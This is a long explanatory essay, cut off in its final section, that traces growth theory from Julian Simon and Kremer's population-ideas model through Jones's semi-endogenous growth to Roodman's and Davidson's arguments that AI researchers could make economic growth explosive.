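# Julian Simon's ultimate resource thesis and the argument that AI could cause explosive economic growth

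## More people, more ideas: Simon's thesis and Kremer's model

Julian Simon (1932–1998) was an American economist known for arguing that population growth makes people richer in the long run. He made this case to general readers in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), whose title refers to the human mind. He reasoned that people invent things and inventions accumulate, so a larger population ends up with more useful knowledge than a smaller one. Growth theorists later used the same idea in mathematical models, first to explain why the human population grew faster and faster over most of history, and later to ask what happens when population growth slows or when AI systems can do some of the inventing.

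In 1981 this was a minority opinion that struck many people as perverse, according to EBSCO's *The Ultimate Resource Argues in Favor of Population Growth*. The standard view, which went back to the British economist Thomas Malthus, was that if more people share a given stock of land, tools and food, each of them gets less. Two farmers on one plot do not grow twice as much as one, and children eat for years before they work. The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich had made the most famous modern version of this argument in *The Population Bomb* (1968), which warned that population growth would exhaust the world's resources and end in catastrophe.

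### Simon's argument

Simon did not dispute diminishing returns, but he thought the Malthusian account stopped too early. In *The Big Economic Picture*, a chapter of the second edition of his book, he wrote that growing populations and rising incomes create a problem, the problem prompts people to search for a solution, and the solution leaves them better off than if the problem had never arisen. A shortage of a raw material such as copper raises its price, which rewards anyone who finds a new deposit, a way to use less of it or a substitute, and people can keep using these inventions after the shortage ends.

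The number of people matters because people come up with new ideas. Simon liked William Petty's 1682 remark that one is more likely to find an ingenious, curious man among 4 million people than among 400. Simon had more than scientists in mind. His examples in *Population's Effects on Technology and Productivity*, another chapter of the second edition, include a taxi dispatcher who deploys the cars a little better and two Illinois men who put a motor on a machine for lifting drywall.

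He granted that while extra children grow up, there is less food and schooling per head, or their parents work harder. To see how long this burden lasts, Simon simulated a rich economy, first in *The Economics of Population Growth* (1977) and again in *The Ultimate Resource*. In the simulation, as in Malthusian models, additional workers spread the existing capital more thinly. Simon added an equation for new technical knowledge, which grows with the number of workers, with total output (which pays for improvements) and with income per head (which pays for education). He then compared populations growing at different rates, such as zero, 1% and 2% a year, under various assumptions about saving and about how strongly extra people raise productivity.

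In every case, income per worker in the faster-growing population first fell slightly below that in the slower-growing one, then overtook it 30 to 80 years after the additional births. Most often this took about 35 years, or some 15 years after the additional child started work. Faster population growth still came out ahead in almost all versions when Simon discounted future income at 5% a year.

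The overtaking follows from the assumption that more workers produce more knowledge, so the simulation is not evidence for it. Simon replied that the older models made an assumption too, because leaving the effect out amounts to setting it at zero, which he thought was surely wrong. The cross-country comparisons he used, beginning with those of the economist Simon Kuznets, found no strong relation between population growth and the growth of income per head. This counts against the simple Malthusian prediction, but Simon conceded that it does not show that population growth raises incomes.

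Simon argued that new knowledge can come only from people's minds. He wrote that physical capital cannot generate ideas on its own, but added in an aside that "perhaps in the future computers might" (quoted from the online text of the chapter).

An obvious objection is that China and India have had enormous populations for a very long time and did not lead the world in technology. Simon answered that poor countries can educate only a small share of their people, so most of their potential inventors never get the chance to invent. To explain why these countries stayed poor, he followed the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who credited Europe's lead to its many small competing states. Rivalry between neighbours limited what any ruler could forbid, whereas a single empire could block improvement everywhere at once. Simon therefore claimed only that more people yield more ideas if they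 have schooling, secure property and the freedom to try things. This condition makes his thesis more plausible but also harder to test, since its defenders can always say that a populous country that stagnated was not free enough.

The public knows Simon mostly for a wager. In 1980 he bet Ehrlich that $1,000 worth of five metals of Ehrlich's choosing would be cheaper after inflation ten years later, and in October 1990 Ehrlich mailed him a check for $576.07, as Marian Tupy of the Cato Institute recounts. Other decades would often have gone the other way: Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, replayed the bet over all 99 ten-year periods from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them. Business cycles, cartels and wars move metal prices over a decade, and a recession can make copper cheap without anybody inventing anything, so the bet says little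 about the supply of ideas. (The longer record is kinder to Simon. Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon Ehrlich Bet* quotes Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, who found the prices of the five metals not much different from those of 1900, although the world now mines 40 times as much copper a year.)

### Kremer's model

A better test would cover the whole of history, which requires a model of how population and technology change together. Michael Kremer (1993) supplied one in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, citing Simon for the view that more people means more potential inventors.

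Economists call ideas nonrival because any number of people can use the same one at once, and the model relies on this. Only one farmer at a time can use a plough, but any number can use its design, and working out the design takes no more work for a billion users than for a thousand. So if each person is as likely as before to invent something, doubling the population doubles the number of discoveries, and everybody can use all of them. Theoretical models of growth already had this implication when Kremer wrote, but economists mostly dismissed it as contrary to the facts. He set out to show that it fits the facts over the long run.

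Let p be the population and A the level of technology, and suppose that the amount of land never changes. Output is

Y = A × p^α

where α lies between 0 and 1, so that each additional worker adds less than the one before. Dividing by p gives income per person, A × p^(α−1), which rises with better technology and falls with more people.

Next comes the Malthusian assumption. Population grows whenever income per person is above some fixed level ȳ and shrinks whenever it is below. ȳ is loosely "subsistence", though it need not mean bare survival. In the simplest version the adjustment is instantaneous, so income never leaves ȳ, and each level of technology supports exactly one population:

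p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Kremer's generous estimate of 1−α, the share of output that goes to land, is one third, which makes the exponent 3. A 1% improvement in technology then supports about 3% more people at the same income per person.

The last assumption is Simon's. Each person's chance of inventing something does not depend on how many others there are. If each invention also improves technology by a constant percentage, then technology grows at the rate δp, where δ stands for inventiveness per person. (Charles Jones, another growth economist, had already questioned this, on the ground that a given percentage improvement may get harder to find.) Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so its growth rate is

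δp/(1−α)

In this population–ideas loop, more people find more ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. This simple version of the loop makes humanity more numerous but no richer, whereas Simon wanted people to be both more numerous and richer.

This loop produces hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the population, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In exponential growth, such as that of animals with unlimited food, the percentage rate is constant and every doubling takes the same time. Because hyperbolic doubling times keep halving, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date.

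### The fit to history

Kremer assembled estimates of world population from one million B.C. to 1990, divided the record into 37 periods, and compared the population at the start of each period with the growth rate that followed. Each additional billion people was associated with 0.524 percentage points more growth per year. If technology advanced independently of population size, population and its growth rate should be unrelated. The fitted line passes almost exactly through zero, as his model predicts, and population accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

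Multiplying the 1800 world population of 0.9 billion by 0.524 gives predicted growth of 0.47% a year, compared with a recorded rate of 0.58%. For 1960, the prediction is 1.6%, and the recorded rate was 2.0%. The table shows the same calculation for other dates. Its last row uses United Nations projections for 2026, as given in Statistics Times' *World population*.

| Year | Population (billions) | Predicted growth (% a year) | Recorded growth (% a year) |
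|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 B.C. | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| A.D. 1 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 1500 | 0.425 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1600 | 0.545 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 1800 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 1900 | 1.625 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 1960 | 3.019 | 1.58 | 2.02 |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 2.33 | 1.81 |
| 2026 | 8.3 | 4.35 | 0.83 (projected) |

The formula misses in 1600 because the Thirty Years' War and the fall of the Ming dynasty devastated central Europe and China in the same half-century. The last two rows need a different explanation. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) reports that growth peaked at over 2% a year in 1963 and has more than halved since. Today's rate is about a fifth of what the formula gives.

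Doubling times show the same break. The estimated coefficient implies that the population should take 95 years to grow from 1 to 2 billion, 48 years from 2 to 4 billion, and 24 years from 4 to 8 billion. On Kremer's figures, the first two doublings took about 112 and 44 years, fairly close to those predictions. The third took about 48 years, twice as long as predicted.

In 1960, the electrical engineers Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had already fitted a similar equation to population estimates, with no economic theory behind it. They calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer presumed that they were joking. The United Nations projects a population of 8.3 billion for July 2026, according to Statistics Times.

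Kremer expected this break, and a fuller version of his model includes it. Birth rates cannot rise without limit, so at some point technology improves faster than population can respond. Income per person then starts to climb, and the demographic transition eventually follows, after which richer societies have fewer children. On this reading, the pattern failed after the 1960s because rising output no longer led to faster population growth. The effect of population on ideas could be as strong as ever, though population figures alone cannot establish that.

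Another possible explanation for the acceleration is that existing knowledge makes new knowledge easier to produce, regardless of how many people there are. Kremer calculated that for this effect to reproduce the historical curve without population growth contributing, a doubling of the level of technology would have to raise its growth rate about eightfold. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate didn't rise by anything close to that. The explanation could still hold if existing knowledge used to help produce new knowledge far more than it does now, but that seems odd given that systematic science replaced tinkering over the same period.

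His second test of the same question compares regions that were cut off from one another. Around 10,000 B.C., melting ice caps raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island north-east of Tasmania. For thousands of years, almost no technology could pass between them. If progress depended only on time, all five should have reached about the same level of technology. If it depended on population, and the regions began with about the same population density, the larger ones should have advanced further.

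By 1500 the Old World was the most advanced. The Americas came next, with farming, cities and the calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, followed by Australia, whose people hunted and gathered. The Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools, which their ancestors once possessed. On Flinders Island, with about 680 square kilometres of land, the last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. That is exactly the order of land area, and if size had nothing to do with it the odds of this ranking would be 1 in 120. (Simon had made a looser version of the point, observing that high civilizations did not arise in thinly peopled Australia.)

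It is a lovely natural experiment, but it has a sample of only five. Larger landmasses also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which would produce the same ranking even if population had no effect on invention. The model also fits the ranking better than it fits the actual population densities. To match the Old World's density of 4.85 people per square kilometre in 1500, Kremer needed a coefficient more than six times the one from his first test. Even with that coefficient, the model predicts only 0.06 people per square kilometre for the Americas, compared with an estimated 0.36. Kremer suggested several possible reasons, including an underestimate of the population in 10,000 B.C. and differences in land quality.

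### How good are the population figures?

Most of the historical series comes from one book, the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined their methods and concluded that their numbers for most countries before 1500 are "little more than guesses". For Burma, the Atlas gives populations back to 400 B.C., but the only quantitative evidence it cites is a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses that began in 1871. McEvedy and Jones defended their world total for A.D. 1 partly by arguing that it fit better with the rising curve everyone expected. Elsewhere, they seem to have estimated a region's population from how many people its type of economy could feed.

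Kremer had already answered part of this criticism. If the figure for some year is too low by accident, growth from that year to the next will look too fast, and the data will show a small population followed by rapid growth, the opposite of what his model predicts. Random errors of this kind should therefore hide the relationship. If McEvedy and Jones filled gaps by drawing exponential curves, that too would favour the rival hypothesis of a constant growth rate. Kremer also repeated the analysis with three other sets of estimates and got coefficients of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.82.

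The reply about random error does not cover the errors in the Atlas, which are not random. Guinnane points out that McEvedy and Jones rounded large populations more coarsely than small ones, so the errors grow with the population and the textbook results no longer apply. The agreement with other data sets is also weaker evidence than it looks, because McEvedy and Jones chose world totals close to those of their predecessors. Where they inferred population from the state of the economy, they built into the data the link between technology and population that Kremer's model assumes.

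The acceleration itself holds up even if Kremer's early population totals are off by a factor of two or three. By his figures, the human population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 B.C., by 0.037% a year from then until A.D. 1, and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600.

The evidence that growth was strictly proportional to population is much weaker. When Kremer gives longer periods more weight, as he thinks proper, the share of variation that population explains drops from 92% to 62%. Yakovenko's more recent *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* fits data from 10,000 B.C. to 2023 and finds that growth was roughly exponential at first, then gradually sped up, and became hyperbolic only around 1700. The long record therefore supports some feedback from population to technology, but gives little reason to treat the coefficient of 0.524 as a constant of human history.

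Kremer warned readers not to take his model as a case for raising birth rates. If people invent less when they are poorer, subsidizing children could slow technological progress in the short run by lowering income per head, although with land receiving a third of output, this would require inventiveness to rise faster than the cube of income. A country of any size can also become rich by using ideas from abroad, as Kremer says Belgium has. More seriously, the model leaves out exhaustible resources and any ceiling on technology, and with either one included, population growth could make people poorer in the long run. Kremer did ask economists to measure the benefits of population growth as well as its costs.

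## Why growth stopped accelerating: harder ideas and fewer births

Kremer's loop requires higher output to lead to more people, but this link broke in the twentieth century. Kenny (2023), in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, explains this demographic transition by arguing that as incomes rise, parents' time becomes more valuable, fewer children die young and schooling pays better, so couples have fewer children and educate them for longer. According to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, women now have 2.3 children on average worldwide, down from 3.3 in 1990, and in more than half of all countries they have fewer than 2.1, roughly the number that keeps a population constant. Kenny also quotes Simon, who in 1994 called human beings the only important resource that was becoming scarcer, since wages kept rising.

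The transition explains why population growth slowed, but not why technology failed to speed up. The world has nearly three times as many people as in 1960, so in Kremer's simplest model technology should be improving nearly three times as fast. Yet Jones (2026) points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. The United States has been at or near the technological frontier for most of that time, so its growth is a rough guide to how fast the frontier moves. Jones argues that ideas still come from people, but each further improvement takes more people.

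### The ideas equation

Jones's theory starts from an equation for the number of new ideas per year:

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is the existing stock of ideas, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how far extra researchers raise the output of ideas. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how the existing stock affects the search for new ideas. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of ideas:

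growth rate = δ × L^λ / A^(1−φ)

In Kremer's simplest model, λ and φ both equal 1, so A drops out and the growth rate is proportional to the number of people. When φ is below 1, A stays in the denominator and lowers the growth rate as knowledge accumulates. If φ is between 0 and 1, old ideas help people find new ones, but not enough to keep the percentage growth rate up. If φ is negative, old ideas make new ones harder to find, as would happen if people made the easy discoveries first.

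Growth can stay steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the top grows at λn. If ideas grow at rate g, the bottom grows at (1−φ)g. Setting the two equal gives

g = λn/(1−φ)

If λ = 6/5, φ = 2/5 and n = 1%, then g is 1.2% divided by 0.6, or 2% a year. A λ above 1 means that researchers help one another more than they duplicate one another's work. If n is zero, so is g. A constant research force would still find new ideas, and income would still rise without limit, but the percentage growth rate would fall towards zero. A one-time doubling of the research force would raise growth for a while and leave income permanently higher, without changing the long-run growth rate.

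Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Research inside the economy produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on n, which is set outside the model. On this theory, sustaining the steady 2% growth of the past 150 years required an ever larger research force.

### Measuring whether ideas get harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested the claim in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the effective number of researchers working on it, which they inferred from research spending. This ratio would stay constant if λ and φ were both 1, but they found it falling everywhere they looked.

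Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Chip density grew by about 35% a year between 1971 and 2014, but sustaining that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year. Yields of major US crops grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them grew between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the economy, research effort has grown 20-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, according to the summary in Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*.

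These figures imply values for φ, because if λ is 1 and growth is steady, 1−φ equals the growth rate of research divided by the growth rate of the technology. For chips this is about 7/35, which puts φ at 0.8. For crops, φ is between about −2 and −4. Chips are therefore a mild example of ideas getting harder to find, despite being the most famous one. Chip research had to expand quickly mainly because chips were improving so quickly. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) draws a general φ of about −2 from the study, or about −1 if λ is 3/4.

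If φ is −2, each doubling of technology cuts the number of ideas that a given research force finds to a quarter, and the percentage growth rate to an eighth. A research force growing by 1% a year would then sustain growth of only a third of 1% a year. Most of the recent 2% must therefore have come from temporary sources, such as a rise in the share of people who work in research, which cannot pass 100%. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* reports that Jones attributes about 1.7 points of the 2% annual US growth since the 1950s to such sources.

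All these estimates treat productivity growth as if it were the growth of ideas. But if researchers kept breeding better seeds and farmers didn't hear of them or didn't dare to plant them, yields would stagnate even though ideas were as plentiful as ever, as Asterisk points out.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, first released in 2025, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) therefore measured separately how much research it takes to get a patent and how much growth a patent brings. They matched US patents to census records of American firms from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose over the period. They fell among publicly traded firms, which helps explain why earlier economists, who often had data only on such firms, thought research was becoming less productive. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more on research obtained about 2.6% more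 patents. By 2016, it obtained about 4.8% more. Counting only breakthrough patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, did not reverse the result.

The second step held up too. At the start of the period, when a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012–2017 the figure was 3.7 points. The part of firms' growth that their own patents do not account for declined. Fort and colleagues suggest that ideas may now spread less easily from one firm to another. Asterisk adds evidence that less productive firms have been gaining market share from more productive ones. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, studied US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and found that the returns to research had risen sharply, but that research results had become obsolete faster as technological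 rivalry between firms grew.

The patent evidence weakens Jones's theory less than the paper's title suggests. If patents stand for ideas, a constant number of patents per unit of research means that φ is 0, and the theory only needs φ to be below 1. Adding the same number of ideas every year still lowers the percentage growth rate of the stock. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates concern the yearly flow of patents, and that more research need not raise the growth rate of the stock. They add that the growth rate of the total patent stock has risen, with large swings. But research inputs tripled over the same period, and a research force that grows fast enough can temporarily raise the growth rate even when φ is below 1.

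The estimate of −2 is more doubtful, at least as a claim about invention. It may describe how hard it has become to raise productivity, for whatever reason, and patents cover only some ideas, perhaps not the ones that matter most for growth. The dispute remains open, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) notes that the alternative explanations have also been criticized.

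### When the research force shrinks

Jones's 2022 paper asks what happens if n is negative. Suppose that the number of researchers falls by 1% a year for ever, and that λ is 1. Measured in years of today's effort, all future research adds up to

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/0.01 = 100

All future discoveries then add up to no more than today's research force would make in a century, so knowledge stops growing and income levels off. Jones calculates that if productivity starts out growing 1% a year, income per person would end up 60–90% higher than today. Even if φ were 1, the most favourable case he considers, income would rise only to 2.7 times today's level.

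Zero population growth has a much less drastic effect. With φ at −2 and the same starting point, a research force of constant size would raise income by about 60% in the first century and to about three times today's level after a thousand years. Income would keep rising without limit, though very slowly.

Better education could offset the loss of people for a time. Jones argues that it could do so indefinitely only if the same number of years in school made each generation more capable than the last at an exponential rate, and nobody has documented anything like that. The world could also draw on a large reserve of wasted talent. In another paper, quoted in For Our Posterity, Jones mentions the potential researchers lost to underdevelopment in China and India and to the barriers facing women inventors. Kenny likewise recommends reducing discrimination in the opportunity to innovate. The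 gains from using this talent could last for decades, but the reserve is finite.

Jones then let parents in his model choose how many children to have. They care about their own descendants, but they don't count how their children's ideas benefit everyone else, so they have fewer children than is best for society. If the resulting population growth is negative, the economy heads for what he calls the "empty planet", where living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes. If society adopts policies such as child subsidies early enough, it can instead reach the "expanding cosmos", where population and income per person both grow exponentially.

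Waiting too long rules out the second outcome, the expanding cosmos. As the population shrinks, the stock of knowledge per person grows, and one more person's ideas add less and less to it. In Jones's calibration, once productivity growth has dropped below about 0.1% a year, even a planner who counts the value of those ideas would let the population dwindle. The expanding cosmos also depends on the model leaving out land and any limit on natural resources, so the scarcity Malthus worried about can't stop the population from growing forever.

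The United Nations (2024) projects that the world's population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Buchholz (2026), in *Global population growth is slowing*, reports the same projected peak, in 2084. In *World Population Prospects 2024*, the UN puts the probability of a peak within this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

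The projected decline after the peak is less than 0.1% a year, far slower than in Jones's example. But he points out that the relevant population is that of the countries that produce ideas, many of which are shrinking sooner. When he wrote, women had 1.7 children on average in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. At 1.4, each generation is about a third smaller than the one before, so the population eventually shrinks by more than 1% a year. A 1% annual decline is therefore a reasonable guess for a world that ends up with Japanese birth rates, though not for the next few decades.

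### AI researchers in place of people

Jones did not offer the empty planet as a forecast. He listed automation and AI among the possible ways to avoid it, since they might improve the production of ideas enough for living standards to keep growing even as the population falls. In his 2026 essay he goes further, calling it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, although he expects weak links, tasks essential to production, to slow the process. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises the essay as predicting only modest effects in the medium term.

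How much AI researchers would help depends partly on the dispute over patents. If Bloom and colleagues are right, the main constraint is the low return per researcher, and a large supply of AI researchers would compensate for it. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* makes this point but then questions the premise, citing work by Fort and colleagues (one of whom, Goldschlag, works at the same organisation). If inventions are plentiful and firms struggle to turn them into growth, more inventors will help less.

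If Jones's equation holds, though, and an AI system can do everything a human researcher does, then L counts both people and AI systems. If the number of AI researchers grows at a fixed rate that nothing in the economy affects, they eventually make up nearly all of L, and their growth rate replaces n in the formula. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, adding 6% more AI researchers every year gives long-run growth of 2% a year, even if the number of human researchers falls by 1% a year. At these rates, AI systems that start as 1% of the research force take about 67 years to outnumber the people.

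If the number of AI researchers grows at a faster fixed rate, they outnumber people sooner and the economy eventually grows faster. At 30% a year, they would outnumber people after about 17 years. Economic growth would rise during the changeover and then settle near 10% a year, which would be extraordinarily fast but still exponential.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu use the same proportionality in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) to explain why the rate of economic growth has been limited in the past. People can reproduce only so fast, which limits how fast the number of researchers can grow, and in a semi-endogenous model this caps economic growth at a similar rate. AI systems don't have that biological limit. For growth to keep accelerating, however, the number of AI researchers would have to grow at an ever faster rate, as it might if higher output were used to fund more of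 them.

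## The case that AI restores the feedback loop

After the 1960s, world population growth fell below Kremer's curve, but growth in total output slowed less because people were also getting richer. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman therefore examined where the long-run trend in gross world product, the world economy's total yearly output, would lead. He did this work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving.

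### Roodman's curve

Roodman's series begins in 10,000 B.C. with 4 million people living on $400 a year each (in 1990 dollars), or $1.6 billion in all, and ends in 2019 at about $74 trillion. The core of his model is the equation

growth rate = c × Y^B

where Y is gross world product, c is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B is 0, growth is exponential. Kremer's simplest model has a B of 1, with population in place of output. Any value above 0 takes the curve to infinity on a definite date. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), gives a preferred estimate of 0.55. At that value, a doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the one before.

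Roodman added a random shock at every moment, since a plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy and therefore how fast it grows afterwards. These shocks greatly affect the timing of takeoff. Among the first 20 histories he simulated from 10,000 B.C., one economy took off by 3000 B.C. and others still had not by A.D. 5000. He hoped the randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but when the model starts from the actual output of 2019, it gives a negligible chance that the explosion never comes. The median date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

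Simple arithmetic gives a similar date. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If every later doubling took 0.68 times as long as the one before, all of them would take about 41 years in total and end around 2060. The model's date is earlier because the fitted curve implies faster growth in 2019 than actually occurred.

Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. He reads the date as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. Output might rise enormously, with AI as the likeliest cause, or collapse if economic activity destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources. He also argues that economists have a better explanation for accelerating growth than for steady growth. Population growth is the usual explanation for the steady kind, but in the United States it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in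 the 2010s while income per person kept growing at much the same pace. (Jones would answer that a rising share of people in research made up the difference.)

When Roodman fits the model to the whole series, actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. The model does worse on a harder test, in which he fits it only to earlier data and predicts the next point. Output in 1820 is then around the 95th percentile of the predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 is also above the 90th. Four consecutive observations since 1990 have been low. The model therefore predicted poorly in the two centuries with the best data, underestimating growth in the nineteenth century and overestimating it in recent decades.

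### A smooth curve or a few steps?

Ben Garfinkel, who commented on drafts of Roodman's paper, doubts that one equation can describe twelve thousand years of economic history. Theories like Kremer's differ from their rivals mainly in predicting that growth was already speeding up long before the Industrial Revolution, and the data for that period are poor. Estimates of early output are mostly population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income, so they also depend on the guesswork in the population figures. If growth was slow and roughly constant for millennia and then jumped, a hyperbola would still fit better than an exponential, simply because it allows the growth rate to rise.

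Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had already modeled history with such jumps. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) described the past two million years as three periods of exponential growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and would double every 6.3 years once industry had fully taken over. His curve missed the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. If the next jump resembled the earlier ones, the economy would then double about every two weeks.

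That last figure is extrapolated from a handful of jumps. The industrial figure has not held up well either. World output took 19 years to double after 2000, whereas Hanson's curve projected that the doubling time would fall towards six years.

Roodman replied that he finds the step view quite plausible, and even that the steps may all be behind us. But he does not think it makes an explosion much less likely, because a series of ever larger jumps that came ever closer together would also lead to infinity. Garfinkel partly agreed, saying that someone who was sure that growth had jumped twice might reasonably give better than even odds that it will jump again.

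The disagreement about past accelerations matters more for what could cause the next one. If growth sped up because more people found more ideas, a large supply of artificial researchers should speed it up again. But if growth sped up for another reason, such as technology becoming good enough for firms to switch to methods that needed less land, as in one well-known model, then the past acceleration isn't evidence about whether AI would cause another.

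### Davidson's report

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, made the case for the first of these explanations. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) examines whether explosive growth, defined as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year, might occur before 2100. At that rate, the world economy would double every two to three years, instead of every 20 to 30.

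His main argument extends the population–ideas loop to AI. He dates the loop's end to about 1880, when the demographic transition reached the rich countries. Growth at the frontier stopped accelerating soon afterwards, as the theory predicts. If AI systems could do the work of researchers, entrepreneurs and factory managers, the loop would resume. New ideas would lead to better software, better chips and more wealth, which would allow more AI systems to run and find more ideas.

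Davidson also took growth models that economists had built to explain the steady growth since 1900 and changed one assumption, allowing machines to replace workers. Most of the models then predicted explosive growth. Finally, he argued that even someone who trusts none of these models should not rule out explosive growth. Annual growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% and a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. About 120 years of steady growth in the leading economies is a short record by comparison, and growth had slowed before, in the first millennium A.D., and then picked up again.

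Economists who forecast growth mostly disagreed. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100. He gave the survey limited weight because it showed respondents only twentieth-century growth rates and had no questions about unlikely outcomes.

Davidson's summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), puts the chance of AI-driven explosive growth this century at 10% or more. He roughly multiplied a chance of at least 30% that human-level AI arrives in time by a chance of at least one third that it then causes explosive growth. He also gave a chance of at least 25% that the world economy will be doubling only every 50 years or so by 2100, or growing about 1.4% a year. If AI does not replace researchers, Jones's theory applies, and growth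 slows as the number of researchers levels off.

The 30% now looks too low. In May 2026 Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028 (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Building a successor is a narrower task than replacing workers in most jobs, but Davidson allowed most of a century for that. Raising the 30% to 90%, with his other assumptions unchanged, would triple his estimated chance of explosive growth to 30%. Most of the remaining doubt would then be economic, about whether AI that can do human work would make growth explode.

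### Why full substitution matters

Davidson uses laptops as an example. A billion new laptops, given to the people who could use them best, would raise output. A second billion would raise it by less, and after ten billion, another billion would hardly matter, because each laptop needs a person to use it. But if AI systems could do anything a person can do with a laptop, people could build more AI systems to use the additional laptops.

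Let K be the stock of capital, which means machines, buildings and equipment. In ordinary growth models, extra capital adds less and less to output because the number of workers is limited. If machines can do all the work, including physical work, they are both the tools and the workforce. Doubling K then doubles output, and

Y = A × K

where A is the level of technology, as before. Suppose that people save a share s of output and invest it in more machines. Capital grows by s × A × K a year, so its growth rate is

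s × A

If a fifth of output goes into new machines and each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year, capital grows by 10% a year, before wear and tear. An idea that makes machines 10% more productive permanently raises this growth rate to 11%, even if nobody has another idea. In today's economy, by contrast, a single idea makes people richer but doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

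AI researchers are part of K, so they also multiply at the rate s × A. Each discovery therefore makes the research force grow faster, and growth keeps accelerating instead of eventually settling down as it did at the fixed rates of the previous section. This holds for any φ below 1, including the −2 Jones drew from the work of Bloom and colleagues. A low φ delays the acceleration, but the number of researchers never stops growing, so A never stops rising. Roodman likewise notes that falling returns to research are compatible with accelerating growth.

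The effect on growth depends heavily on how much of the work machines take over. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, in their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, separate models in which AI lets capital reproduce itself from models in which it also lets capital improve itself. In the equations above, if machines do all the production but technology stands still, growth jumps to s × A and stays there. If human researchers keep improving technology at their old pace, growth rises steadily, though output remains finite at every date. If machines also do the research, faster growth brings faster discovery, and output reaches infinity at a finite date. But if production still needs people for tasks that machines cannot do, the laptop problem returns and extra capital adds less and less output.

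In Kremer's loop, higher output fed more people, so income per person stayed flat. In the AI loop, higher output pays for more machines, so average income per person rises with output. Most of that income would go to the machines' owners, at least before taxes.

### Software that improves software

A narrower loop needs no new factories. Suppose the number of computer chips is fixed and AI systems do all the research on AI software. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or run them faster. If A now stands for the efficiency of the software, L is proportional to A, and the ideas equation becomes

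growth rate = constant × A^(λ + φ − 1)

Growth accelerates if the exponent is positive, that is, if λ exceeds 1−φ. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies their output by 2^λ, but it also makes the next doubling take 2^(1−φ) times as much work. With λ = 1, successive doublings might take 12, 8.5 and 6 months if φ = 0.5, but 12, 17 and 24 months if φ = −0.5.

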